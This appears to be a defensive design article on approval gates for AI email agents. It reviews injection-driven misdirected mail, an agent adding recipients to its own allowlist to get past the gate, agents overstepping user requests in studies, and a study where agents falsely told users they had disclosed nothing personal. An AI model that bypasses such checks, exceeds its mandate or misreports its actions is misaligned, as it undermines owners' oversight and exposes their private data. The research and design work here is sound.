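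Without this check, the agent could show Ana a question to the plumber and then add a stranger in Bcc. It could also replace `sink.jpg` with her tenancy agreement under the same file name, so the fingerprint has to cover the contents of each file. A link to a shared document is harder to protect, because the document's owner can change it after Ana approves the link. The gate can attach a copy instead, or warn her that the contents may change.

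*Gmail Manager*, a program that connects agents to Gmail, has an optional procedure of this kind. One function checks and stores a message, and a second delivers the stored copy when given its ID, so an agent can't change the address or text when it calls the second function. But if the agent can make that call without Ana, it can send the message without anyone's approval, so confirmation should happen on a screen that only she can operate.

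Even a small change needs a new decision. An exception for minor corrections would require software to judge which changes are minor, and changing a single digit can alter a bank account number or the time of a visit. If Ana edits the text herself, the gate stores her edit as a new version, and she approves it by pressing send. If she asks the agent to rewrite the text, the gate holds the rewrite as another message for her to review.

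#### No answer means no

If Ana doesn't respond to an approval request, the message should expire unsent. If silence counted as approval, every pending message would be sent when she was asleep or her phone battery was dead, including any that an attacker had caused the agent to write.

The right waiting time depends on the errand. The FastMCP2 Google Workspace Platform, an open-source server whose code appears on Glama, waits 300 seconds for an answer and then reports that it has not sent the email. Not sending is safe, but 300 seconds is too short for someone in a meeting. A day would suit most of Ana's errands, with an earlier deadline for an email that would become useless sooner, such as a request for a visit on Thursday. An approval should also expire, so that the email does not go out too late if the mail provider is down for hours after Ana agrees.

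When a message expires, the gate should notify both Ana and the agent. She can still revive it, but as a new proposal with its details checked again.

#### Preventing duplicates

Ana might approve the message on her phone and then, seeing no change, approve it again on her laptop. The gate should claim the message in a single database operation that only one request can complete. Her second approval then won't send a duplicate, because the message is already on its way.

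The agent can also create a duplicate by submitting the message twice. Comparing fingerprints won't reliably catch this, because a model rarely writes the same email in exactly the same words. The gate can instead give each errand an ID and look for a message from that errand to the same recipient. If one is waiting, the gate returns that message's record. If one has been sent, the gate asks Ana whether she wants to send a second email, even if she has since added the plumber to her list.

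### What the approval request shows

The request has to contain enough for Ana to decide without searching her mailbox. For the plumber's message, it could look like this:

| Item | What Ana sees |
|---|---|
| Recipients | To: `tom@reedplumbing.example`. Cc and Bcc: nobody |
| Why the gate held it | This address is not on your list, and you have never written to it |
| Source of the address | An email from `peter.holm@holmlettings.example`, received on Monday at 08:50, with a button to open it |
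| Your request | "Ask the plumber Peter recommended to come and look at the leak" |
| Text | The whole message, as the plumber will see it |
| Attachments | `sink.jpg`, which Ana can open |

The gate should fill in these items from its own records, since a hostile email may have misled the agent. The agent program can record her request before the model reads any mail. The gate can often find the source of an address by searching the mailbox for the earliest email that contains it. If the search finds nothing, the screen should show the source as unknown, since the model may have invented the address.

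Many emails contain the same text twice, once as plain text and once in HTML, which allows fonts and links. Most mail programs display the HTML version. The FastMCP2 server takes the two versions from the agent as separate inputs, but its confirmation request shows only the first 300 characters of the plain text. Ana could see a harmless question in the request while the HTML version contained her bank details. Forwarding is worse, because the confirmation request identifies the original email by an ID and shows none of its contents.

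A safer gate would generate both versions from one text and show Ana all of it, though this helps only if she reads it. The gate should not load images from the web when it displays the message, because the Superhuman attack sent private data through that kind of request.

### What the gate tells the agent

The agent needs an answer straight away, even though Ana may not decide until later. A structured reply has fixed fields that both the model and ordinary code can read:

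```
{
  "status": "held",
  "sent": false,
  "held_id": "m-417",
  "reason": "recipient_not_listed",
  "unlisted": ["tom@reedplumbing.example"],
  "expires": "2026-12-01T09:12",
  "resubmit": false,
  "next_step": "Tell Ana that the message is waiting for her."
}
```

The `sent` field is separate from `status` so that neither the model nor the surrounding program mistakes a successful call for a delivered email. The FastMCP2 server creates this risk by returning `success=True` when it saves a message as a draft, even though the accompanying text indicates that the email was not sent. A model that read the text would probably avoid this mistake, but a program that checked only `success` would record the task as finished.

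The agent learns from the `resubmit` and `next_step` fields that it should stop trying and what to do instead. It could ignore these fields, so the gate still needs the duplicate checks. The agent can use `held_id` to ask about the message later without submitting it again.

When a server blocks a message, its reply to the agent must never suggest a way around the owner. If an agent program can't display a confirmation request, the FastMCP2 server blocks the message by default and returns a list of solutions. The first is to add the recipient to the allowlist, and the reply names the tool that does it. Another is to change a setting so that the server sends the message anyway. This advice is useful to a developer, but the model receives it too. The code on Glama includes tools for adding and removing entries, so an agent with access to them could put the plumber on the list and send the message,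 and one as persistent as the models in Anthropic's report might well do so.

After Ana decides, the gate should return a final result to the agent. A rejection can include a short comment from her, such as "wrong plumber", and should include an instruction not to look for another address unless she asks. An approval should include the text that was sent. If Ana changed Wednesday to Thursday, an agent that had only its own draft would put the visit on the wrong day in her calendar.

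### Permission for later messages

If the plumber answered with a question, Ana would have to approve the agent's reply too. A standing permission would cover later messages, but the wider it is, the less the recipient check protects her.

| Permission | What it covers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One message | The exact version Ana saw | She has to approve every reply |
| One thread | Replies to the same people in one conversation | The plumber, or a thief in his mailbox, can ask the agent for more information |
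| One address | Any later message to the plumber | The permission outlasts the repair and covers every subject |
| All mail | Any message to anyone | No recipient check remains |

ChatGPT's general permissions for connected apps depend on the type of action and the connected account. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels: ask every time, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow all actions. When ChatGPT asks about an action, the user may be able to deny it, allow it once, allow future low-risk actions, or choose "Always allow". OpenAI does not offer "Always allow" to members of managed workspaces or for actions that need additional safety review, which OpenAI says may include sending an email. If the option is available for a mailbox, choosing it would permit email to anyone, because the setting does not specify recipients.

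OpenAI's Apple Messages plugin, which lets ChatGPT read and send iMessage, SMS and RCS messages from a Mac, offers a narrower permission. By default, ChatGPT asks the user to approve both the message and its recipients, according to Business Standard's *ChatGPT Apple Messages Plugin*. The user can then let it send later messages to that chat automatically. OpenAI warns that this removes the last chance to review a message, and recommends approving each message separately in chats that could contain misleading or untrusted instructions. 9to5Mac mentions a known issue with tasks that disable approval prompts, so users should check that the prompts appear before relying on them.

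By OpenAI's standard, Ana should not give the plumber standing permission, because she has never met him and the agent will read whatever he writes. She could reasonably accept the risk for a few emails about appointment times if the gate blocks attachments and ends the permission after the visit. Her sister is a better candidate for standing permission.

Permission for an email thread also needs a stricter definition than permission for a chat, because each email has its own list of recipients and the next reply can include people who were not on the last one. The gate should store the approved addresses with the thread and hold any reply addressed to anyone else.

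Ana needs a page where she can see and withdraw her standing permissions. Withdrawing one does not disconnect the agent from the mailbox. Similarly, in OpenAI's ChatGPT, an app whose permission is changed keeps its access to the account until the user disconnects the app.

### Three systems that hold messages

#### An open-source Gmail server

The FastMCP2 server comes closest to Ana's policy. Glama's *Gmail Elicitation System Test Suite* describes the server's allowlist and its confirmation step for untrusted recipients. Elicitation is the MCP feature that lets a server request input from the user during a tool call.

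When the agent calls the send function, the server replaces any group names with the members' addresses. It then checks every address in To, Cc and Bcc against the list. If they are all listed, it sends the email without asking. Otherwise, it shows the user the request and lets them send it, save it as a draft, or cancel. The function call stays open while the user decides, so if they choose to send, the server uses the same text and addresses that the agent submitted. If the server crashes before the user decides, the email isn't sent.

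The code has two serious gaps. If the allowlist is empty, the server sends every message without asking for approval, so an owner who installs it and forgets to fill the list has no protection. The reply function also doesn't check recipients. Its "custom" mode accepts any addresses, so the agent could email anyone, including a thief, by "replying" to any message in the mailbox. Applying the allowlist check to replies would close the second gap.

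Some agent programs can't display the approval question. Depending on the owner's setting, the server then blocks the message, saves it as a draft or sends it anyway. The code identifies these programs partly by the wording of an error, and it accepts phrases as general as "not found". If the owner has chosen to send anyway, an unrelated error containing those words would cause the server to send a message that nobody had approved.

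#### Google's confirmation form

The confirmation form that Google's Workspace servers return is also an elicitation, for which MCP defines three answers. "Accept" submits the form, "decline" is an explicit no, and "cancel" means the user closed the form without choosing. A gate like Ana's should reject the message if she declines, but keep holding it until the deadline if she cancels, because she may have closed the form by accident.

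A newer version of MCP lets a server send the user to a web page instead of a form. The user's decision then goes from the browser to the server, so the agent program cannot fill in the answer. This helps only if the agent can't operate that browser, because an agent that can click buttons in Ana's signed-in browser could approve its own messages.

#### Moderation in Microsoft Exchange

Microsoft's Exchange mail server offered a similar control for human senders long before email agents existed. An administrator can require approval for mail to a particular group, or for any message that matches a rule, such as one to an outside recipient. Exchange stores the original in a special mailbox and sends the moderators a request with buttons to approve or reject it. It delivers the original if a moderator approves it and notifies the sender if a moderator rejects it. In the hosted version, the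 message expires if nobody answers within two days, and the sender gets a notice.

Exchange keeps an exact copy of the message, treats no reply as a refusal and tells the sender what happened. Two of its features would not suit Ana. If only some recipients need approval, Exchange splits the message and delivers it to the others immediately, which could again leave the landlord waiting for a plumber who never got the email. Exchange also sends its approval requests by email, and Ana's agent, which reads her mailbox, may be able to answer them. Her requests should go to a separate app on her phone instead.

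### The plumber's message, from draft to delivery

On Monday morning, Ana asks her agent to contact the plumber Peter recommended. The agent finds the plumber's address in Peter's email and submits a message at 09:12. The message describes the leak, includes the photo, suggests Wednesday and gives the building's entry code so the plumber can let himself in.

The gate finds an unlisted address, stores the message and returns the "held" reply. The agent tells Ana that the message is waiting for her and goes on to other work.

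Ana opens the request on her phone at 10:40 and opens Peter's email from the same screen. She checks that it came from his usual address and sees that it contains the plumber's address. She deletes the entry code from the message because she does not want to give it to a stranger, and changes Wednesday to Thursday. The gate saves the edited message as a second version with a new fingerprint. Ana approves this version and allows replies to the plumber in this thread, without attachments, until Friday.

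Her connection is slow, so she presses the button again. The gate has already claimed the message, so the second press has no effect. Gmail accepts the email at 10:43, and the gate returns the final text to the agent, with Thursday as the day of the visit.

After lunch, the plumber replies that he can come at four and copies `office@reedplumbing.example`. The agent confirms the time to the plumber alone, and the gate lets that reply through. If the agent had replied to both addresses, the gate would have held the message, because Ana's permission doesn't cover the office address.

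## Do people catch a bad message when they are asked to approve it?

Ana noticed the entry code in the plumber's message and deleted it before she approved the rest. The send gate would also have logged an approval if she had pressed the button without reading, so no one can tell from the log alone how much her decisions protect her.

### Approval, correct approval and detection

The approval rate is the share of held messages that Ana approves. The accuracy of her approvals is the share of approved messages that were fine to send. The catch rate is the share of bad messages that she refuses or corrects. It measures protection but is the hardest of the three to observe, because nobody knows how many bad messages she missed.

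Suppose a share $b$ of held messages is bad. If Ana catches a share $c$ of the bad ones and wrongly refuses a share $f$ of the good ones, her approval rate is $(1-b)(1-f) + b(1-c)$. If 1 in 200 held messages is bad and she never refuses a good one, she approves 99.5% of messages when she catches every bad one and 100% when she catches none.

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Approvals that are correct | Catch rate |
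|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Catches one bad message in five | 99.9% | 99.6% | 20% |
| Catches three in five | 99.7% | 99.8% | 60% |
| Catches every one | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |

If one message in 200 is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of messages, and a reviewer who reads nothing approves 100%. So when bad messages are rare, we can't tell from a high approval rate whether reviewers are careful.

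The best-known published approval rates come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the 97% figure as a sign that many users click without reading. That may be right, but careful users would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all of them were safe.

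Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything from habit. However, they can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they caught an error. Experienced users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They may be watching the work as a whole instead of single requests. But software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

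### How many planted errors people catch

Researchers have to plant errors to measure how often people catch them. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and spending. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, and 34 of the 113 participants decided on every action themselves.

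In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 12 approval decisions each about email, documents and purchasing. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set.

Two other studies tested whether people notice bad work when they aren't asked to approve each action. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave 303 people tasks to complete with an agent that an attacker had compromised, then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) had 36 programmers work with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code that passed the visible tests.

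| Study | Bad items caught | How it differs from approving an email |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13.6% | Testers judged technical commands, and their own files were not at risk |
| Yan | 59.6% | Over a third of the actions were bad, and some were arguably helpful |
| Hossain and colleagues | 45.0% to 75.8%, depending on the display | Half of the requests were bad |
| Li and colleagues | 8.6% to 25.0% noticed something, depending on the warning | Most participants had no specific action to approve |
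| Dissanayake and colleagues | 39% (28 of 71) | Programmers inspected and repaired code over several minutes |

Much of the difference between the results probably comes from how often participants saw something bad. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had reason to suspect every second request. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among ordinary ones, which is closer to Ana's situation. But Anthropic published its result to support replacing these prompts with an automated check, and its testers had nothing at stake, so they may have read less carefully than owners would.

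Yan's figure depends on what counts as an error. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 30 approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, although the task didn't include one. Many travellers would welcome that call, and if it isn't counted as an error, the catch rate rises to 68%. Only seven people approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling, but 12 let the assistant read private messages. The 34 people spent about eight seconds on each decision.

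Catch rates also fell during long sessions. Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation, the loss of attention to a repeated signal, would explain this, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked through them fastest.

Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have missed something. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed a hidden defect. They caught 12 of 24 defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that the alertness a failure produces can fade quickly. A better display doesn't necessarily make reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new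 way of presenting an agent's steps helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but barely improved their final accuracy.

#### Judging a drafted message

*Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024) describes the closest parallel to Ana's task. Each of 300 people wrote a message for one of six situations, such as answering their mother's question about work. They then compared it with an agent's draft that contained sensitive information, such as confidential details about their employer. They saw no mention of privacy until they had chosen.

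Nearly half of participants (48%) preferred the agent's draft or thought both were good. Participants later rated how harmful each disclosure was. By those ratings, harmful disclosure was 15.7% in the messages they had written themselves. It rose to 38.4% if only a clear preference for the agent's draft counts as acceptance, or 55.0% if "both look good" counts too. Only 28.3% of participants chose their own, less revealing draft and gave privacy as a reason. Most of the others judged the drafts on qualities such as tone and wording.

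The participants were comparing drafts of an invented person's message, and they might have been more careful with their own secrets. But they had just written their own version, usually without the sensitive details, and Ana won't have done that before she reads the agent's draft.

### Browser warnings and medical alerts

People heed some security warnings most of the time. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past 9% to 23% of warnings about malware and phishing sites. SSL warnings appear when a browser can't verify a site's identity, and users continued past 33.0% of them in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

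Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, whereas many SSL warnings came from harmless faults such as a badly configured server. The approval requests Ana gets are more like the SSL warnings, since most are for messages she wants to send. They are also less alarming than a full-page warning that advises against continuing. Akhawe and Felt found that users were less attentive when warnings were more frequent, which is consistent with Anthropic's figures for long sessions.

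A review of older experiments suggests that laboratory studies can make people look more careless than they are. In a 2007 study of a bank's website, 53% of all participants continued past an SSL warning, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In a later experiment, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to continue. The studies of agents may have the same bias.

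A doctor who overrides a drug-safety alert may be ignoring it, or may know that it doesn't apply to the patient, so an override rate is as ambiguous as an approval rate. *Black Box Warning* cites more informative evidence from a study in which erroneous alerts from prescribing software increased prescribing errors overall.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The radiologists could see the image, as Ana can see the email, but they had to judge a suggested answer to a hard question. Ana often only has to recognise that she doesn't want something sent.

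### Good messages read for each bad one stopped

If a share $b$ of held messages is bad and Ana catches a share $c$ of those, she reads $(1-b)/(bc)$ good messages for each bad one she stops. Suppose 1 message in 200 is bad, so a batch of 200 contains an average of 199 good ones. If Ana catches 60% of the bad messages, she stops an average of 0.6 per batch and reads $199/0.6 \approx 332$ good messages for each bad one she stops. If she catches 20%, she reads $199/0.2 = 995$.

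If the gate held three messages a day, she would stop a bad one about every 111 days at a 60% catch rate and every 333 days at a 20% rate. The 60% rate is close to Yan's result. The 20% rate is nearer to the results from Anthropic and from Li and colleagues, and it may be more realistic for someone who sees a bad message only every couple of months. The figure of 1 bad message in 200 is an assumption, because nobody has published the share for personal mail.

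The choice of which messages to hold matters as much as the reviewer's attention.

| Share of held messages that are bad | Good messages read per bad one stopped, at 60% | The same, at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 332 | 995 |
| 1 in 20 | 32 | 95 |

An inattentive reviewer whose queue is well chosen reads fewer good messages for each bad one they stop than an attentive reviewer whose queue is poorly chosen. This comparison doesn't count any bad messages that a narrower rule no longer holds for approval.

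Reviewers also refuse messages they should have approved. Participants in Yan's study who decided on every action refused about 6% of the actions the task required. If Ana did the same, she would refuse about 12 good messages in every 200 while stopping 0.6 bad ones, so about 95% of her refusals would be mistakes. She would probably refuse fewer good messages, since Yan's participants saw bad actions frequently.

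### Changes to the approval request

#### Fewer requests

The evidence is mixed on whether asking people less often counteracts habituation. In a second group in Yan's study, a model approved some actions automatically, which cut the number of requests from 18 to 10. The remaining requests included all seven bad actions. Participants blocked 53.9% of the bad actions, no better than the 59.6% blocked by the group that decided on all 18 requests.

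A third group set rules in advance for categories such as spending money or sending information. They saw 10.9 requests on average and stopped only about 40% of the bad actions. Most of their rules required the assistant to ask first, and they approved two-thirds of the bad actions it asked about.

Sessions of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to matter. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates longer sessions in which each request makes the user more likely to approve the next one. The best policy depended on the assumed rate of fatigue, and reducing the number of requests helped only if the important ones remained.

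A system can drop some approval requests without giving up all protection. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut Claude Code's prompts by 84% by running commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage they can do. Ana's allowlist similarly removes requests about recipients she has already judged.

#### Stating what is unusual

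Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the approval request, each with 20 people. In one scenario, a user lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor, but the agent attaches a file built from the raw invoices. The recipient and the file name both look normal.

| What the request showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
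| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The benefit of the final statement is uncertain. After adjustment, the statement lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The statement described the effect without calling it a violation, so participants still had to compare the effect with the restriction.

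A specific warning helps most when people can check it easily. In Li and colleagues' study, an alert that interrupted the user after suspicious output raised the share who noticed a problem from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches, but only from 9.3% to 15% for the mail task. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking an email's authenticity. The study gives inconsistent sizes for its warning groups, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A button that opens the email containing the plumber's address would therefore probably help Ana more than a stronger warning.

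Warnings can also reassure people. Participants who saw the stronger warnings but noticed no attack often reported more trust in the agent afterwards, and some took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected. This finding and the radiologists' results are reasons for the gate to show facts such as "you have never written to this address" rather than verdicts such as "this message looks safe".

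#### Showing the recipient before the text

None of these experiments varied whether the recipient or the text came first. People approved fewer bad requests with Hossain and colleagues' second version, which added the exact details of the action, including the recipient, than with the short description. Because the recipient was added along with other details, the result doesn't show how much seeing the recipient helped.

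The results also suggest that errors visible in the request itself, such as a forbidden recipient, are easier to catch than errors that depend on earlier steps. With the combined statement, participants approved 7 of 40 bad requests where the error was visible and 22 of 80 where it depended on earlier steps. Putting the address first is sensible because it has no downside, but no one has measured how many more mistakes Ana would catch.

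#### Delay and retyping

Browser data don't clearly show that requiring more clicks stops people from continuing past a warning. Firefox required three clicks to pass an SSL warning and Chrome required one, and Firefox users continued less often. But for malware and phishing warnings, Chrome required two clicks and Firefox one, and Chrome users still continued more often, about a quarter of the time compared with about a tenth for Firefox users.

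In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This doesn't show that a forced wait would help, because finding and repairing a defect takes time, and people can look at something else while they wait.

Retyping an address can help catch a lookalike. Suppose the agent wants to send Ana's bank statement to `peter.holm@holrnlettings.example`, a lookalike of her landlord's address. If the gate hides this address and prompts her to type the one in her tenancy agreement, the two won't match. The address has to be hidden because she may otherwise copy the false one from the screen. This check is too slow for everyday mail, but it could suit a first message containing bank details or identity documents.

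#### A second reviewer

A second reviewer adds protection only by catching what the first one misses. Anthropic ran its automated check on the same 1,053 dangerous commands that its testers saw. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%. The testers blocked 143, but the check had missed only six of those. Together, they would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 13.6% of all the commands, so the two tended to miss the same ones.

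The division of work between the user and an automated check may be different for email. A model can detect a bank statement going to a stranger, but it may have no record of which plumber Ana phoned. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what its user wanted, the automated check missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. Ana can judge her own consent better than a model can, so an automated check could add a warning to a held message and leave the decision to her. A second human reviewer would have to read her private mail, and none of these studies tested one.

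### When an imperfect reviewer still helps

A low catch rate alone does not justify removing the approval step, because even a reviewer who catches 20% of bad messages stops some that an unsupervised agent would have sent. In Yan's study, the people who decided on every action blocked about four of the seven bad actions that would otherwise have gone ahead.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) offers weaker support. Its 22 participants used websites with deceptive designs on their own and also supervised a recording of OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, using such sites. They avoided harmful preselected options 80% of the time when supervising and 33% when working alone. But supervision narrowed their attention to the agent's chosen path. The experiment compares supervising an agent with working alone, so it doesn't measure how much better a supervised agent does than an unsupervised one.

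The approval step helps only while Ana keeps using it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review was a factor in 105 of them, and in 80 the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some of these users had switched off all prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had used the mode that bypasses permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.

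Ana also shouldn't give the agent more freedom on the assumption that she will catch its mistakes. Yan's participants reported feeling very much in control under all three designs, even though those who set their own rules stopped far fewer bad actions. If Ana connected her bank account because she has to approve every action anyway, but caught only 20% of the bad ones, she could be worse off than with a more limited agent and no approval step.

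An attacker who can keep trying will also defeat a partial filter, as Willison argues. If Ana catches 60% of bad messages and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of five gets through is $1 - 0.6^5$, or 92%. If she catches only 20%, the chance is 96% after two attempts. If the gate instead pauses all mail to unlisted recipients after her first refusal and she investigates the cause, the attacker's chance stays at that of a single attempt, 40% or 80%, because the first attempt she catches ends the attack.

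## What can go wrong with a message to a permitted recipient?

A recipient allowlist controls who receives the agent's mail but not what the mail contains. Ana's dentist and landlord are both on her list, so the allowlist would let the agent email her blood test results to either of them. The dentist may need the results before pulling a tooth, but the landlord has no reason to see them.

### Why the right recipient depends on the content

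Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy, accounts for this difference. *IDP-Bench* (2026) credits it to Helen Nissenbaum, who introduced it in 2004. Under the theory, passing on information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five parameters that all have to fit: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the terms on which it is passed on.

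The allowlist checks only the recipient, but whether a message is appropriate also depends on whom the information is about and the terms on which it is shared. The dentist may receive Ana's blood test but not her sister's. Ana once gave the landlord a bank statement to prove her income, but that doesn't entitle him to a new one whenever he asks.

Ana could list permitted pairs of recipient and information type. With 20 recipients and ten types, she would have to decide on 200 pairs, and the list would still leave out the subject and the terms. The model that writes the email therefore makes most of these decisions.

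### How often agents send the wrong information

PrivacyLens, a 2024 test, gave models written scenarios and checked one final action, such as an email. Leading models leaked private information in over 25% of cases, even when instructed to consider privacy. *Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt some of these scenarios with working Gmail and Notion accounts, so the agent had to find the material itself. The leak rate of OpenAI's o3 rose from 17.4% to 26.3%, partly because failed and repeated searches left the agent with sensitive material but without the harmless document it needed.

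Later tests cover more of what a personal agent does. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) has workplace tasks in which the agent finds four items the recipient needs and four the recipient should not see. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) uses a simulated personal workspace with a messenger, a calendar and a to-do list. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) gives agents sequences of about six tasks, with new mail arriving between tasks. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests combinations of models and agent frameworks on 11 applications, including Gmail and WhatsApp.

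| Study | Size of test | Tasks with at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 150 tasks, one model | 26.3% |
| Fu and colleagues | 125 tasks, nine models | 15.8% to 50.9% |
| Goel and Gurevych | 117 tasks, 15 agents | 13.7% to 98.3% |
| Staab and colleagues | 5,873 tasks, six models | 10.5% to 31.9% |
| Guo and colleagues | 936 tasks, 12 agents | 32.5% to 94.4% |

The highest leak rates come from tests designed to be difficult. Goel and Gurevych searched for everyday requests that made other agents leak, and they advise using the results to compare agents, not to predict leaks in real use. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. None of these figures estimates how often Ana's agent would leak in an ordinary week, but they show that recent models can't reliably leave out what a recipient shouldn't see.

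Even a low leak rate adds up over many messages. The model with the lowest rate in Staab and colleagues' test leaked in 10.5% of single tasks but in 47.1% of six-task sequences. This is close to the rate expected if leaks were independent across tasks, $1 - 0.895^6 \approx 49\%$.

Ana would rarely notice a leak from the agent's results, because between 85.6% and 92.3% of leaks happened in tasks that the agent completed successfully. In one of Goel and Gurevych's runs, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check a to-do list and send a colleague a status update with the remaining items. The agent sent all 12, including errands for a plumber, a vet and a dry-cleaner. Ana also couldn't rely on the agent's own report instead of checking the message. *AgentTell* (2026) examined 4,663 sessions in which browser agents had leaked information, and in 34.5% of them the agent told the user that it had disclosed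 nothing personal.

Agents protect obvious secrets better than everyday details. On average, Guo and colleagues' agents leaked 17.1% of the credit card details they were supposed to protect, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. The landlord can learn from a booking when Ana's flat will be empty.

Agents may also be less careful with familiar people. Fu and colleagues found that agents generally leaked more to people within the company than to outsiders. If personal agents behave the same way, they will be least careful with the people an owner is most likely to put on an allowlist.

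Fu and colleagues also found that agents that conveyed more of the needed information tended to leak more. But an agent can convey what the recipient needs without leaking. In Goel and Gurevych's test, Claude Opus 4.7 included everything the recipient needed in 81.2% of tasks and leaked in 13.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything in 96.6% and leaked in 98.3%.

### When the agent lacks the deciding fact

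An agent can also leak information because nothing it has read shows that the information is restricted. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder contains a handbook, a set-up guide and a "Team Reference Sheet", and the agent shares all three. Neither the sheet's name nor its listing shows that it contains pay guidance that only managers and the personnel department may see.

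They call this a policy-invisible violation. The user asked for the action and it looks reasonable, but it breaks a rule that depends on facts missing from the model's context. The table lists their eight types, with examples adapted to Ana's mailbox.

| Type | What the agent doesn't know | Example for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Context boundary | The conversation began in a private setting | Plans from a family discussion go to the landlord |
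| Text-output leakage | Something the user typed is confidential | Ana mentions her salary, and the agent repeats it in an email |
| Oversharing | One file in a folder is restricted | A folder about the flat also contains her passport scan |
| Audience restriction | Only certain people may read a document | A letter meant for her sister goes to the dentist |
| Accumulated session leakage | Material read earlier must not reach this recipient | A summary for the landlord includes her blood test |
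| Cross-context dataflow | The recipient is the party the document concerns | Her notes for a rent dispute go to the landlord |
| High-value resource protection | A routine-looking item is important | The agent deletes emails that prove she paid a deposit |
| Temporal validity | The relationship has ended | Medical details go to a dentist she has left |

#### The test and its results

Wu and Gong wrote 120 cases set in a company, half of them risky and half safe. The company's records contain 30 contacts and 40 documents, and include three people named John Chen, one of whom is a lawyer who has left the company. The tools return ordinary business data without confidentiality labels. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, ran every case with instructions to be proactive and avoid unnecessary questions. People reviewed all 600 runs and changed 32 of the original labels.

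| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| No added safeguard | 286 violations in 300 risky runs (95.3%) |
| General company rules in the prompt | 122 violations in 300 risky runs (40.7%) |
| A filter that searches visible text for sensitive patterns | Caught 122 of 304 violations, with 5 false alarms |
| Sentinel, which has the company's records | Caught 267 of 304 violations, with 5 false alarms |

The total of 304 includes 18 violations in cases designed to be safe. The general rules helped some models much more than others. Violations fell to 25% of risky runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano, because a rule about restricted documents is of limited use when the model can't identify which documents are restricted.

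Sentinel, Wu and Gong's system, applies each proposed action to a temporary copy of the company's records and checks the result against seven rules. If an agent reads an internal financial report and later tries to email a summary to an outside partner, Sentinel treats the email as disclosing everything the agent has read in the session and blocks it. Sentinel can also ask for clarification, as it did in 10 of the 37 violations counted as missed. A gate that passed its questions to the owner might have stopped some of those violations.

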